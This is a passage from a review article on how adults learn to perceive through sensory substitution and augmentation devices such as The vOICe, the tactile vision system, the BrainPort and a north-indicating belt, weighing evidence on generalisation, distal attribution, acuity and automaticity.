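# Sensory Substitution, Sensory Augmentation and Late Sight: How Far Adults Can Learn New Percepts and Concepts

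## What are these devices, and what would count as learning a new percept?

Sensory substitution conveys information that one sense normally carries, such as sight, through another sense, such as touch or hearing. Most sensory substitution devices serve blind people. A typical example is The vOICe, which the engineer Peter Meijer introduced in 1992. The wearer has a video camera and stereo headphones connected to a computer, which turns each camera image into a sound, or soundscape. The soundscape scans the image from left to right, so time represents horizontal position, while pitch represents height and loudness represents brightness. A bright line rising from left to right becomes a rising tone. According to *‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, proficient users can use these sounds to distinguish the shapes of objects, identify the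 objects and locate them in space.

Sensory augmentation conveys information that no human sense normally carries. A group at the University of Osnabrück in Germany developed the feelSpace belt, which contains a compass and a ring of small vibrating motors. The version in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* has sixteen motors. Only the one facing north vibrates, so when the wearer turns left, the buzz moves round the waist to the right. In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016), nine people wore such a belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks. In the sixth week, one of them said that direction was "one information more that is always available".

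Newly sighted people were blind from birth or early infancy and gained sight later through surgery, such as cataract removal. Their case is the reverse of sensory substitution, in which a familiar organ such as the ear receives an unfamiliar kind of signal. In late sight, the eye begins to do its natural work, but the brain has no practice interpreting its signals. Since nobody designed the eye's code, a trainer cannot explain it to the patient beforehand, as one can with The vOICe. Philosophers have long argued about such patients because of Molyneux's question of whether someone who knows a cube by touch would recognise it on first seeing it.

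In all these cases, a person learns to perceive through an unfamiliar channel, often as an adult. Age probably matters a good deal. In people with unusual sensory experience from birth or very early life, brain areas that usually serve vision can take over processing spatial sound. Nardini, Scheller and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* that this flexibility is much less evident later in life.

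### How the devices work

*Sensory Substitution* (Lenay, Gapenne and colleagues, 2004) divides these systems into three components. A sensor converts energy such as light or sound into a signal, a coupling system (usually a small computer) recodes the signal, and a stimulator delivers the result to a working sense organ. These are the camera, computer and headphones in The vOICe, and the compass, control unit and motors in the belt. The description also fits the tactile vision substitution system (TVSS), which the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues developed in the 1960s. Its standard version reproduced a camera image on the skin with a grid of 400 vibrating points.

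Lenay's group built about the simplest device that works, with one light-sensitive cell on a finger and one vibrator in the other hand that is either on or off. A single buzz doesn't indicate where the light is. Yet after several minutes of moving the arm and hand freely, blindfolded people could point towards a light source and judge roughly how far away it was. They had learned how the buzzing came and went as they moved. Psychologists call this kind of lawful relation between a perceiver's movements and a sensory signal a sensorimotor contingency. When the hand stopped moving, the impression of an object in space disappeared.

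An engineer can change one component and keep the others, and much of the learner's difficulty depends on the code in the coupling system. In the TVSS, a square in the camera image becomes a square of points on the skin, and people already know what squares feel like. Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, point out that The vOICe offers no such match because its code is largely arbitrary. Even the direction of north can be coded in different ways. Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues (2022), in *Can perception be extended to a “feel of north”?*, built a headset called the NaviEar that imitates wind blowing from the north. A bubbling sound plays at full volume in both ears when the wearer faces north, fades in the right ear as the head turns east, and stops in both ears when the wearer faces south.

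Whether a device substitutes or augments depends on what its sensor picks up, since the rest of the hardware can be identical. A vibrating belt that signalled obstacles to a blind wearer would be substitution. Researchers also use the terms more loosely. *How well do you see what you hear?* mentions a very broad sense of substitution that includes ordinary reading, because sight takes the place of hearing speech, while *Sensory substitution and augmentation techniques in cerebral visual impairment* counts echolocation (finding objects by their echoes) as augmentation. Nardini and colleagues apply "augmentation" to experiments in which sighted volunteers learn a new sound for a position they can also see, although strictly only the code is new because vision already provides that information.

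Some sensory augmentation needs no electronics. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* describes people who implant small magnets in their fingertips. The magnets tug near a power transformer or a microwave oven, and the wearers say the field feels like an invisible bubble whose shape they can explore by moving their hand. The magnet acts as both sensor and stimulator.

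### Percepts and concepts

A percept is what a person is aware of perceiving, rather than what they infer or are told. Someone who hears a knock on the left has a percept of its direction. Someone reading a compass usually has no percept of north, because the needle is a symbol that they have to interpret. Witzel and colleagues draw the same contrast and say that a device would have to make north present to its wearer in the way the direction of a knock is.

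A concept is a way of sorting or thinking about things that a person can apply to new cases and use in reasoning. Someone with the concept of a shadow, for example, can enter an unfamiliar room, learn that the chair's shadow falls to the right, and conclude that the lamp is on the left. A person blind from birth can do this after a few lessons in how light travels, without ever having had a percept of a shadow. So it is unclear what changes when a device supplies the percept. Lenay and colleagues write that blind users of the TVSS discovered shadows, and the way near objects hide far ones, as "perceptive concepts" quite new to them. This could mean that the users gained a new concept, or only a new way to apply one they already had.

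The answer also matters to people who study AI, because some models learn from signals that humans do not sense, and others find patterns in ordinary data that nobody had noticed. If people can learn to perceive such patterns, or at least to reason with them, they can check what a model has found instead of having to take its output on trust.

### Six tests, in order of strength

Researchers who say that someone has learned to perceive through a device may have any of several quite different results in mind. From the weakest evidence to the strongest, they are roughly these:

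1. The person can tell apart the items that the training contained.
2. The person uses the code correctly on items that were not in the training. This is generalisation.
3. The person experiences the signal as coming from an object out in the world, and no longer from the skin or ear where it arrives. This is distal attribution.
4. The person interprets the signal fast and without effort, and cannot simply switch the interpretation off. This is automaticity.
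5. The signal merges with the older senses. The strict form of this is cue combination, in which two signals about one property give a single estimate that is more precise than either signal alone.
6. The person reports a new quality of experience, which differs from merely hearing a tone or feeling a buzz.

A person can pass any of the first five tests and fail the next, because something simpler than a new percept is often enough to pass.

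Learners can succeed on a small set of trained items by memory alone. Witzel and colleagues complain that much of the evidence for these devices comes from very specific tasks with few stimuli, where a learner may have memorised which pattern goes with which shape, much as people know their own doorbell. Learners with the same accuracy can also differ a good deal in how much effort they need. In *Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, a structured order of learning cut response times on correct trials by about 25 per cent without any loss of accuracy.

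Generalisation rules out rote memory but not reasoning. In one NaviEar task, the phone drew each target direction at random from the full circle, so there was no list to memorise, and the ten participants became faster and more accurate over about five days. But they could make sense of the signal from the start. Anyone who understands that a louder sound in the left ear means north is somewhere to the left can handle a direction they have never heard before. Witzel and colleagues suspect that their participants used the device as a sort of auditory compass and worked out what the sound meant by thinking.

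Distal attribution is harder to pin down, partly because it has several parts. Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues (2005), in *There is something out there*, distinguish noticing that the signal depends on one's own movements, taking an outside object to be its cause, and placing that object in a space where it could have been somewhere else. They blindfolded sixty students and fitted them with headphones that carried a hidden webcam, whose images a computer converted into sound. The students were told only that they would hear unfamiliar sounds. The students spent twenty minutes moving about in front of a luminous object, which some also moved by hand or with a lever, and then rated seven explanations of the sounds on a scale from 0 to 10.

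Students whose movements affected the sound rated explanations that included such a link 5.3 on average, and those that did not 1.4. A control group, who heard recordings from other people's sessions, gave 2.3 and 6.7. So the link is easy to detect, but the object is harder to infer. The correct explanation, that a device on the head was filming a lit object and turning the picture into sound, was never the favourite. Students gave the highest rating, 6.4, to the explanation that sensors turned the positions of the head and hand directly into sound, with no object involved.

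Those students had no training, and trained people do report more. *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* quotes Bach-y-Rita's group in 1969 describing users to whom the information seemed to come from in front of the camera, not from the vibrators on their backs. This may take many hours of practice. The early TVSS users had 20 to 40 hours, while wearers of a vibrating glove in *The Unfolding Space Glove* said nothing that pointed to distal attribution after about two. Deroy and Auvray add that the evidence is mostly users' own reports. That is a serious limit, because a belief about the source of a signal is easy to mistake for an experience of that source. A sonar operator can correctly take a blip to be a ship miles away while still having to work at the interpretation.

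There are better tests for automaticity, since an automatic interpretation should affect people even when they try to ignore it. Witzel and colleagues had blindfolded NaviEar users walk short paths from memory and told them to ignore the sound, which was wrong on some trials. If the sound had become an automatic part of their sense of direction, it should have pulled them off course, but it did not, either before or after training. Ten participants are too few to exclude a small effect, but if they had come to perceive north as directly as they hear a knock, the effect should have been large.

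Passing such a test would not prove that someone had learned a new percept. Literate adults read automatically, which is why they are slow to name the ink colour when the word "green" is printed in red, but the meaning of a word is not a percept in the way that red is. Witzel and colleagues therefore treat automaticity as necessary but not sufficient for a new percept, so failing the test is more informative than passing it.

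To test whether a new signal merges with a familiar one, experimenters compare judgements made with each signal alone and with both together. If two independent, equally noisy signals combine perfectly, the spread of the judgements shrinks by about 30 per cent compared with either signal alone. Nardini and colleagues report that new signals do combine with familiar ones after brief training, though the gain can fall short of this ideal. They found no forced fusion, in which a person can no longer set one of the two signals aside. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026) gave 78 people an hour of training with a new depth cue, and only some of them combined it with a familiar one. Repeat measurements suggested that this difference between individuals was stable.

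So merging can evidently come before automaticity, and not every learner goes through the list in order. *A new audio cue to object weight resembles a naturalistic weight cue* describes a signal that was useful but didn't behave like a natural one. People learned a pitch that indicated how heavy an object was, and it helped them plan how hard to lift. The next test was based on the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. If the sound had worked as size does, a pitch that signalled a light object should have made the object feel heavier. Participants instead judged it lighter, as people would if they were taking the sound into account in their answer.

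The remaining evidence is what people say about the experience. In *The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation*, Kaspar, König and colleagues (2014) found that the belt's vibration became, over time, a kind of spatial information for its wearers. Eight of the nine reported a new sense of space, while none of the control participants, who trained their navigation without a belt, did. But König and colleagues found that the belt did not significantly improve wearers' ability to find their way back to the start after walking a winding path. Half of the NaviEar users also reported after-effects, such as still hearing the bubbles after taking off the headset, although the misleading sound had never pulled them off course.

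Knowing what the device was for, and being asked every week about their sense of space in the belt study, may have shaped the wearers' reports. Or the change may have been real, and the walking task, with fourteen people in all, not sensitive enough to detect it. Reports of new experience are the most direct evidence of a new percept, but on their own they are also the easiest to doubt. Nardini and colleagues therefore propose measuring performance, brain activity and experience together, an approach they describe as still in its infancy. In their first interviews, volunteers learning to use a new sound as a cue to depth often noticed the sound and the sight one after the other, and after training they could come to experience them together.

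## What can blind people learn to perceive through touch?

Bach-y-Rita's group in San Francisco described the TVSS, a system that turned camera images into vibrations on the skin, in *Nature* in 1969 and gave a fuller account the next year. The user sat in a dental chair beside a television camera on a tripod, turning two wheels to aim the camera and using a lever to zoom. Electronics converted the picture into a grid of 20 by 20 points and sent it to 400 vibrators in the back of the chair, which pressed on the skin with tips 1 mm wide. Each vibrator buzzed 60 times a second when its spot in the picture was bright and stayed still when it was dark, so the system had no shades of grey. The tips were 12 mm apart and covered a square of skin about 25 cm across. When the camera pointed at a white cup on a dark table, the user felt a cup-shaped patch of vibration.

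The *Nature* paper, as excerpted in Active Archives' *A vision substitution system*, mentions six blind people with extensive training. In *Seeing with the skin*, White, Saunders and colleagues (1970) tested 25 people blind from birth, five who lost their sight later in childhood and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people. Most of the striking results come from just eight blind participants, the only ones who spent more than 40 hours in the chair.

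### What trained users could recognise

Some tasks needed almost no practice. Newcomers could centre a white disc in the camera's view, tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one and describe how a stripe was moving, and blind and blindfolded people did about equally well. Recognising objects took longer. The experienced users practised on about 25 objects, including a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. They sometimes needed 15 minutes of scanning to identify a new object, but often only ten seconds by the fifth encounter. New objects also took less time as the collection grew, so the users were learning how to explore with the camera as well as what each object felt like.

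They could then name several objects on a table and describe their arrangement, even when a near object partly hid a far one. The camera looked down at the table at a shallow angle, so objects further back made a patch higher on the skin, and users found this cue particularly useful. One user, a psychologist blind from birth, had explained to students for years that an object takes up more of the visual field as it comes closer. He had an "aha" experience when he felt a patch swell on his back as an object approached the camera.

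*Sensory Substitution and Augmentation* (Macpherson, 2018) reports that after about thirty hours, users could recognise laboratory staff by their faces. One user identified a woman called Betty and added that her hair was down, her glasses were off and her mouth was open. That is remarkable for 400 points that are either on or off, though the user knew Betty and probably had few other people to choose from.

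Not everyone got this far. Some users struggled with details inside an outline, such as facial features or folds in cloth, for many hours after they could recognise objects by their contours, while one person described the shape of a hole in an object on his first day. White and colleagues also say they studied their experienced group so closely partly because its members had proved adept. The results therefore show what good learners can do, but give little indication of how many people would learn as well.

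### Why it mattered that users moved the camera

White and colleagues asked people to say whether a shape was a circle, a square or a triangle. With a fixed camera and no feedback, their accuracy was still close to chance after 60 trials. When the experimenters corrected their mistakes, they reached 60 per cent correct after 54 trials and took about six seconds per answer. When they could also pan the camera across the shapes, they made no errors in the last 18 of 54 trials and answered within about a second.

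This is partly because panning sideways across a vertical stripe shifts the vibration across the back, while panning sideways along a horizontal stripe changes nothing, so each movement gives information about the shape. Early in training, people tended to sweep a shape into and out of view, which suggests they were reading the changes at its leading edge.

But some tasks did not require movement. Six blind users with 15 to 40 hours of experience judged whether fine stripes were vertical or horizontal, mostly without moving the camera. Six sighted people made the same judgements by looking at the 400-point pattern on a screen. Together, the two groups made one mistake in 480 trials. In a harder task, both groups judged whether a photographed checkerboard tilted away at the top, bottom, left or right. The blind users, who all scanned during this task, got 83 per cent right and took 8.4 seconds,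 while the people looking at the screen got 97 per cent right and took 2.8 seconds. The blind users could easily feel the axis of the tilt, but had trouble telling which edge was nearer.

People described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, and objects in front of them when they moved it. White and colleagues proposed that people perceive a stable outside world when, and only when, the input shifts in exact step with their own movements. The philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë later developed a similar idea, in which users have to master the device's sensorimotor contingencies, the ways its input changes as they move.

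Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, explains the same observations differently. On this view, the brain infers the most probable cause of the vibration, which for a feeling on the back is usually something touching it. Moving a camera doesn't normally change what touches your back, so when the vibration changes as the camera moves, that explanation becomes improbable. The user also has to know where the camera is pointing, because a patch high on the array shows where an object is relative to the camera, not to the body. People who move the camera themselves get this information from their own muscles and joints. If the information is what matters, someone who doesn't control the camera but is told, or can feel, where it points should do just as well.

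Briscoe supports this with an experiment by Siegle and Warren, who put a light sensor on participants' index finger and a single vibrator on their back. Participants swept an arm back and forth and estimated the distance to a lamp. Each arm posture that turned on the vibrator gave a line toward the lamp, and the lamp lies where several such lines cross. This triangulation requires knowing where the finger points, but no other knowledge of how sensations depend on actions.

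The ideal test of whether control matters would give two people the same movements and sensations while only one of them is in control. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) came close in *Where Is the Action in Perception?* They fixed two hand-held devices, which turn distance into vibration, to one wooden bar, so that when one participant moved the bar, the other's hand moved with it. The 35 pairs judged which of two objects, 5 cm and 8 cm wide, was wider. Those in control were right 70.8 per cent of the time and those moved passively 72.1 per cent, which is no real difference.

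Several participants said afterwards that they had simply counted how long each buzz lasted, which they could have done without perceiving width at all. So although the result seems to support Briscoe, it is weak evidence about whether control matters for perceiving. Macpherson considers the question open, and that seems right.

### Did the objects seem to be "out there"?

The best-known first-person account is *Experience of Tactile Vision* (1974), in which Guarniero, a user blind from birth, describes his three weeks of training. Soon after he learned to scan, the sensations no longer seemed to be on his back, and he became less and less aware of the pins. At this stage, objects had a top and bottom and a left and right but no depth, and he could not say where this flat space was.

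Losing awareness of the skin is different from perceiving an object at a distance, which is called distal attribution, but a report of the first is easily mistaken for a report of both. Other users did describe depth. White and colleagues mounted two white rods on a slowly rotating turntable in front of the camera, and some sighted people spontaneously described the moving pattern on their backs as moving in depth the first time they felt it. Several blind users described it the same way after spending an hour turning a similar turntable themselves and feeling what happened to an object on it.

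Users' behaviour also provides some evidence. When someone suddenly turned the zoom lever, so that the patch on the back grew quickly, users sometimes ducked. In Macpherson's account, they moved their head and body backwards, towards the vibrators and away from whatever the camera was pointing at. If they had been responding to something on the skin, one would expect them to move forwards. But White and colleagues mention these startles only as occasional events, and give no count and no comparison with an equally sudden vibration that didn't represent an approaching object. Macpherson also points out that well-practised people may be able to judge very fast that something is coming without experiencing it as in front of them.

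No one noticed that the grid had a wider space down the middle, at least twice the normal gap. A stripe that crossed the grid seemed to move smoothly, although the touch had jumped across the space. We would expect this if users attended to the scene and not to their skin, but they may just have been unable to feel the wider space. Twice the normal gap is only about 24 mm, and by Macpherson's figures most people cannot tell two points on the back from one until the points are 36 to 75 mm apart.

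Later experiments have confirmed the practical side of distal attribution much better than the experience of objects as out in space. People with very simple devices can point at a target and estimate its distance, as Siegle and Warren's participants did. This shows that they know where the object is, but they could know that as a sonar operator knows where a ship is, without experiencing it there. The evidence for the experience is still mainly users' reports, and the experience seems to require long training. Early TVSS users usually had 20 to 40 hours, and one person had 150, according to *The Unfolding Space Glove*. *Designing sensory-substitution devices* adds that only people who trained actively with the equipment came to have the experience. Most laboratory studies since then have been far shorter, so they are a weak test of the original claim, whatever their results.

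### How much 400 points can carry

A modest digital image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, takes 640 × 480 × 8, or about 2.5 million bits. One pattern on the TVSS takes 400 bits, one for each vibrator, so it can carry about one six-thousandth of the image's data. Real images are repetitive, so a good summary of one needs far fewer bits, but still far more than 400.

The skin's spatial acuity limits the detail further. If two points on the back must be at least 36 mm apart to feel separate, a 24 cm square has room for about seven distinct positions along each side, or 49 in all. If they must be 75 mm apart, it has room for four per side, or 16 in all. *Relative vibrotactile spatial acuity of the torso* similarly reports that judgements became less accurate as the spacing between vibrators on the back decreased from 30 to 20 to 13 mm. The vibrators in the TVSS were even closer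 together, at 12 mm.

White and colleagues believed that the crude display limited what people could perceive, and that the skin could take in more. Yet they also mention that people detected small details nearly as well with half of the vibrators off, which is hard to explain if the display was the limit. The two-point threshold isn't a hard limit either, since people can use movement and the overall pattern of stimulation to pick up more than the threshold suggests. That may be the best explanation for how people recognized faces and telephones. A user who pans and zooms receives a long series of poor images, and can combine them over ten seconds to get information that no single image contains.

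### From the back to the tongue

The obvious remedy was to stimulate a more sensitive part of the body. People can tell two points apart at 2 to 4 mm on the fingertip and at around 1 mm on the tongue. Using the tongue also leaves the hands free. The tongue suits electrical stimulation because saliva conducts well and the nerve endings lie close to the surface, so a weak current is enough and no moving parts are needed.

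Bach-y-Rita's group therefore built the Tongue Display Unit, a small plate of electrodes that rests on the tongue and receives images from a camera. One version, described in *Neural Networks Mediating Perceptual Learning in Congenital Blindness*, has 100 electrodes in a 2 cm square. Wicab sells a later version, the BrainPort, which has a head-mounted camera and 394 electrodes on a plate 25.8 mm wide, in a 20 by 20 grid with three missing at each of two corners. Half a century of development has made the display much smaller and easier to wear, but has not increased the number of points.

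The acuity that users reach with a tongue display depends on the camera as much as on the tongue. Sampaio, Maris and Bach-y-Rita reported in 2001 that users of a 12 by 12 grid of electrodes reached 20/430, which means they needed details about 21 times larger than a normal eye does. (The usual threshold for legal blindness is 20/200.) *Brain-Machine Interfaces to Assist the Blind* gives 1/90 for trained users in another study, or details 90 times larger. If 20 columns of electrodes cover a view 30 degrees wide, each column covers 1.5 degrees, or 90 minutes of arc. A normal eye can resolve about one minute, so the acuity is 1/90. Zooming in until the view is 7 degrees wide gives roughly 20/430, but the user then perceives only an area about as wide as a fist at arm's length.

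The tongue doesn't feel detail equally well all over. In *Poor resolution at the back of the tongue is the bottleneck* (Pamir, Canoluk and colleagues, 2020), 15 people, blind and sighted, tried to name capital letters that the BrainPort presented on their tongues. They got 69 per cent right when they could trace the letter with the tip of the tongue, 45 per cent when they had to keep the tongue still, and 39 per cent when the device drew the letter stroke by stroke on a still tongue. Guessing would give 4 per cent. The letters stayed on for about six seconds on average, and most people used all the repeats allowed.

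In an earlier study, drawing Japanese characters stroke by stroke on the abdomen raised recognition from 20 to 95 per cent. Pamir and colleagues think this method failed on the tongue because the back of the tongue has too coarse a sense of touch. The top of each letter lay there, and when people made mistakes with a still tongue, they tended to choose letters with a similar bottom half. Stronger current at the back didn't help. So users explore the plate with the tip of the tongue, much as the eye moves its sharp central region over a page, and this takes time. When Vincent and colleagues presented basic shapes for only half a second, performance was not significantly better than chance.

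### Who learns to use the BrainPort

The US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of the BrainPort in June 2015. In the studies the agency considered, 69 per cent of the 74 people who completed a year of training passed an object recognition test. Deroy and Auvray cite an estimate that it takes about eight hours of training to reach a reasonable level with a tongue display, and say that most users of tactile devices can walk around and avoid obstacles within an hour or two.

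But these figures tend to describe the people who complete the training. *Preparing participants for the use of the tongue visual sensory substitution device* (Pamir, Jung and Peli, 2022) reviews the training of 29 blind adults, nine blind from birth and 20 who lost their sight later. Only 17 completed all the steps, as the 2020 paper also reports. Of the rest, some made no progress even after 12 hours, while others lost interest, could not feel the strongest stimulation, or could not keep the plate in their mouth.

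Hours of training did not explain who reached an advanced stage, but performance in the first two sessions predicted it well. This makes it less likely that persistence will bring most people up to the level of the best users. It also agrees with White and colleagues, who noticed in 1970 that one newcomer could do in a single session what took others many hours.

Pamir and colleagues add that people recognised things mainly by using their knowledge of the possible answers. Someone who knows the object is a cup, a ball or a banana needs only to feel whether it is long or has a handle. Outside the laboratory there is no such list, so a high score in such a test may not carry over to a kitchen. Pamir and colleagues call the generalisability of the skill "still questionable". The same doubt applies to the TVSS experiments, which used 25 familiar objects, although participants took less and less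 time to recognise new objects, which is some evidence against it.

In practice, blind people barely use these devices. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* attributes this to designs that are not yet optimal and to the mental effort of using them. A user who needs ten seconds of close attention to identify a telephone can usually find it faster by hand.

### Letters learned in one place and recognised in another

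A user who recognises the letter A from vibrations on the belly might have learned its shape, or only how that patch of skin feels when an A is there. Moving the vibrators to another part of the body can test this, because a user who has learned the shape should still recognise the letter. Bach-y-Rita's group had long maintained that users kept their skill after such a move, but controlled tests came late.

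In 2014, Arnold and Auvray tested people on letters presented to the belly, thigh and shin, trained them on one of these surfaces, then retested all three. People improved as much on the untrained surfaces as on the trained one, whether or not the untrained surface was next to the trained one. A comparison group that took both tests without training improved less. The equal improvement is surprising because practice with simpler tactile tasks, such as judging the direction of fine ridges, tends to help only at the trained spot and at places whose representations in the brain lie close to it.

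So people had learned something about the letters that wasn't specific to one patch of skin. This fits generalisation, although the place was new and the letters were the same. It doesn't show distal attribution, because most of us can recognise a letter traced on our palm or back while still feeling it there. Some of what transferred may have been a general skill, such as attending to the ends of strokes, rather than a representation of each shape.

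## What can people learn to recognise when images are turned into sound?

Hearing can follow much finer patterns than touch can, especially fast-changing ones such as speech, and Meijer designed The vOICe to use this ability. In *An Experimental System for Auditory Image Representations* (1992), Meijer kept the image-to-sound code as direct as possible, reasoning that a more compressed one might drop details the listener needs and would probably be harder to learn.

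### From a picture to a second of sound

The 1992 system reduced each camera image to 64 rows and 64 columns of pixels, in 16 shades of grey. It played one column at a time, with a separate tone for each row, and a click marked the start of each image. One image holds about 16,000 bits (64 × 64 pixels at 4 bits each), some forty times as much as one pattern on the TVSS.

*Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility in image to sound mapping* (Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues, 2025) used a standard version with tones from 500 to 5,000 Hz and a scan of 1.05 seconds, so each column lasts 16.4 milliseconds. The tones are spaced exponentially, which suits the ear because it hears equal ratios of frequency as equal steps in pitch. Each tone is about 3.7% higher than the one below, a step of about two-thirds of the interval between neighbouring piano keys. The 63 steps from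 the bottom row to the top multiply the frequency by 10, so row *n*, counting from the bottom, has a frequency of 500 × 10^((*n* − 1)/63) Hz. The two lowest tones are 500 and 519 Hz, and the two highest are 4,821 and 5,000 Hz.

A thin bright line from the bottom left corner to the top right has one bright pixel in each column, so the listener hears a single tone climb from 500 to 5,000 Hz in about a second, like a quick upward whistle. Halfway across, the tone is at about 1,580 Hz, the midpoint in pitch though not in hertz. An X produces a rising and a falling whistle that cross in the middle. A horizontal line produces one steady tone. A vertical line produces all 64 tones at once for 16 milliseconds, which sounds like a short burst of noise.

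Columns this short make neighbouring low-pitched rows hard to tell apart. In 16.4 milliseconds, a 500 Hz tone completes 8.2 cycles and its 519 Hz neighbour completes 8.5, so it is hard to tell whether one tone was playing or both. As a rule of thumb, you can separate two tones of duration *D* if their frequencies differ by at least 1/*D*, because one then gains a full cycle on the other. For a 16.4-millisecond column, 1/*D* is 61 Hz. Neighbouring rows are 3.7 per cent apart in frequency, and that gap only reaches 61 Hz for the pair at about 1,640 and 1,700 Hz. By this rule, a single column cannot separate adjacent rows below roughly 1,700 Hz, which covers slightly more than the bottom half of the picture. When Meijer recorded the sounds and computed pictures back from them, the bottom of each picture came out distorted, but much less so when the scan took twice as long.

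Meijer's own criterion, in the *Basic Design Considerations* section of his 1992 paper, is twice as strict. It requires a gap of 122 Hz between neighbouring rows, which only the top dozen rows meet. With evenly spaced tones and a one-second scan, it allows a picture of about 50 by 50 pixels.

Adding pixels doesn't remove this limit. In *Generalized learning of visual-to-auditory substitution in sighted individuals*, Kim and Zatorre (2008) used a version with 176 columns, 144 rows and a two-second scan. Each column lasts 11 milliseconds, so tones need to be 88 Hz apart to be separated. Even the top two rows differ by only 80 Hz, so no column can separate neighbouring rows.

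The limit applies to details that are one column wide. A long horizontal edge sounds for many columns, which gives the listener time to hear its pitch precisely. Tones that are close in frequency also mask one another. Meijer estimated from hearing research that people might separate only 20 to 30 tones sounding together, although they can notice much smaller changes in the pitch of a single tone. So a simple line drawing should lose far less in the conversion to sound than an image of a cluttered street.

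Meijer has since argued, in *Beating the Frequency-Time Uncertainty Principle*, that a trained listener might do better than 1/*D*. That limit holds for someone who knows nothing about the source of the sound. Someone who knows the 64 frequencies has only 64 loudnesses to work out in each column, and a recording with 20,000 samples a second provides 328 measurements per column. If there were little noise, a computer could calculate the loudnesses from these. Whether a brain can learn to do anything similar is an open question, and Meijer allows that it might take many years of use or never happen.

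*EyeMusic*, by Abboud, Hanassy and colleagues, describes a device designed to fix two faults of earlier ones, which often sounded unpleasant and mostly left out colour. It also turns an image into a soundscape, but it uses musical notes, with different instruments for different colours. The notes come from a pentatonic scale, which has five notes to the octave, like the black keys of a piano. From 500 to 5,000 Hz, this scale would have room for only about 17 rows, but its smallest step, 61 Hz at 500 Hz, is just enough for a 16-millisecond column to separate. The image therefore has fewer rows, but the listener has a better chance of telling them apart.

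### How small a letter can blind users make out?

In *‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, Striem-Amit and colleagues (2012) tested nine adults who had been blind from birth or early life. Each had a weekly two-hour lesson alone with a trainer for several months. They trained for an average of 73 hours, ranging from 32.5 to 101. They practised with hundreds of still images, including Hebrew letters, digits, faces and body postures, and with a live camera mounted on glasses.

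The test was the "tumbling E" used in eye clinics, in which the person says which of four directions the letter points. The sound repeated until the user answered, after about nine seconds on average. Each letter size had 16 trials, and users passed a size by getting more than 60 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best user reached an acuity of 20/200, the median user 20/360 and the worst 20/600. Five of the nine did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness.

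These scores are impressive for people who have never seen, but the images were coarse. The camera's view was 66 degrees wide. If the 176 columns divided it evenly, each covered about 22 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). A 20/200 letter is 50 minutes tall, so it spans little more than two pixels, and a 20/400 letter spans between four and five. An E needs at least five to show three bars with gaps between them, so on these figures the smallest letters that people passed had no separate bars. People may have heard which side of a small blob was heavier, because the spine of an E puts more of the letter on one side. Using this cue is a real skill, and people with blurred eyesight can do the same on a chart, but it is not enough for reading, which requires telling many letters apart.

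The paper's comparison with touch also needs some care. It uses an acuity of 20/860 for a tongue display, but the 20/430 mentioned earlier is not much worse than the acuity of the paper's median user.

*Color improves "visual" acuity via sound* (Levy-Tzedek, Riemer and Amedi, 2014) reports a tumbling E test of 13 blind and 10 blindfolded sighted people using EyeMusic, which plays different colours on different instruments. Adding colour improved their acuity. A likely reason is that listeners can tell two instruments apart even when the notes are close in pitch and time.

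There is less evidence for skills outside such tests. Striem-Amit and colleagues say that their trainees could copy the posture of a person standing a few metres away and walk through crowded corridors without hitting obstacles. One trainee, with an acuity of 20/400, recognised facial expressions on live faces. The paper shows this in films but gives no success rates.

### Finding things by sound

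Reaching for an object also requires knowing where the camera points. In *Seeing ‘Where’ through the Ears*, Proulx, Stoerig and colleagues (2008) studied 13 sighted people who wore blindfolds for the tests. Eight used The vOICe only during the four test sessions. Three also wore it in daily life for at least four hours a day, two of them for 21 days and the third for 10. The other two never used it.

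In the first task, one of 18 lights in a row was on, and participants had to find and press it. Those who used the device only in tests needed 8.4 presses on average in the first session and 3.2 in the fourth. The daily users went from 3.3 to 1.5. People without the device ran their hands along the row and needed about 15 presses, but they found the light in eight seconds, while the daily users took 38 seconds and the test-only users 80.

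A harder version, in which any of 164 lights might be on, gave these averages:

| Group | Presses to find the light | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 74 | 46 seconds |
| Device in tests only | 7.4 | 92 seconds |
| Device in daily life | 2.5 | 58 seconds |

So the daily users could locate the light to within a button or two, but feeling for it at random was at least as quick. In a third task, participants had to find everyday objects on a table covered with black cloth. The daily users learned to reach straight for an object with their hand already shaped roughly to fit it, while people without the device swept their arms across the table.

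Daily use clearly went with better performance, but it is hard to say why. Three weeks at four hours a day is at least 84 hours of practice, far more than the tests provided, so the extra hours may explain the advantage rather than the everyday setting. Two of the three daily users were also chosen from many volunteers for their motivation. These two wore a blindfold day and night, which made no consistent difference. The targets were also about as easy as possible, since each task had only one lit button or one object on a dark background.

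### Do people learn the code or remember the sounds?

Much of what a device user needs to recognise will be new, so it matters whether people who do well on trained images have learned the code. Kim and Zatorre tested this by playing sighted people a soundscape and asking them to choose the matching image from five, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

In their first experiment, one group practised with feedback over two sessions but got no explanation of the code, while the other got an explanation and no practice. Both did better than chance, and the experiment found no overall difference between them, even on the images the first group had practised. For simple figures, hearing the rule explained was about as useful as a few hours of training.

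In the second experiment, eight people received an explanation and then nine two-hour training sessions over three weeks. Before training, they picked the right image out of five 49 per cent of the time when the choices were clearly different abstract figures, and 30 per cent of the time when the choices were photographs of scenes. At the end of each week, they took tests on that week's training images and on new ones. They scored higher on the training images, but those scores stayed flat, while scores on the new images rose, mostly during the first week.

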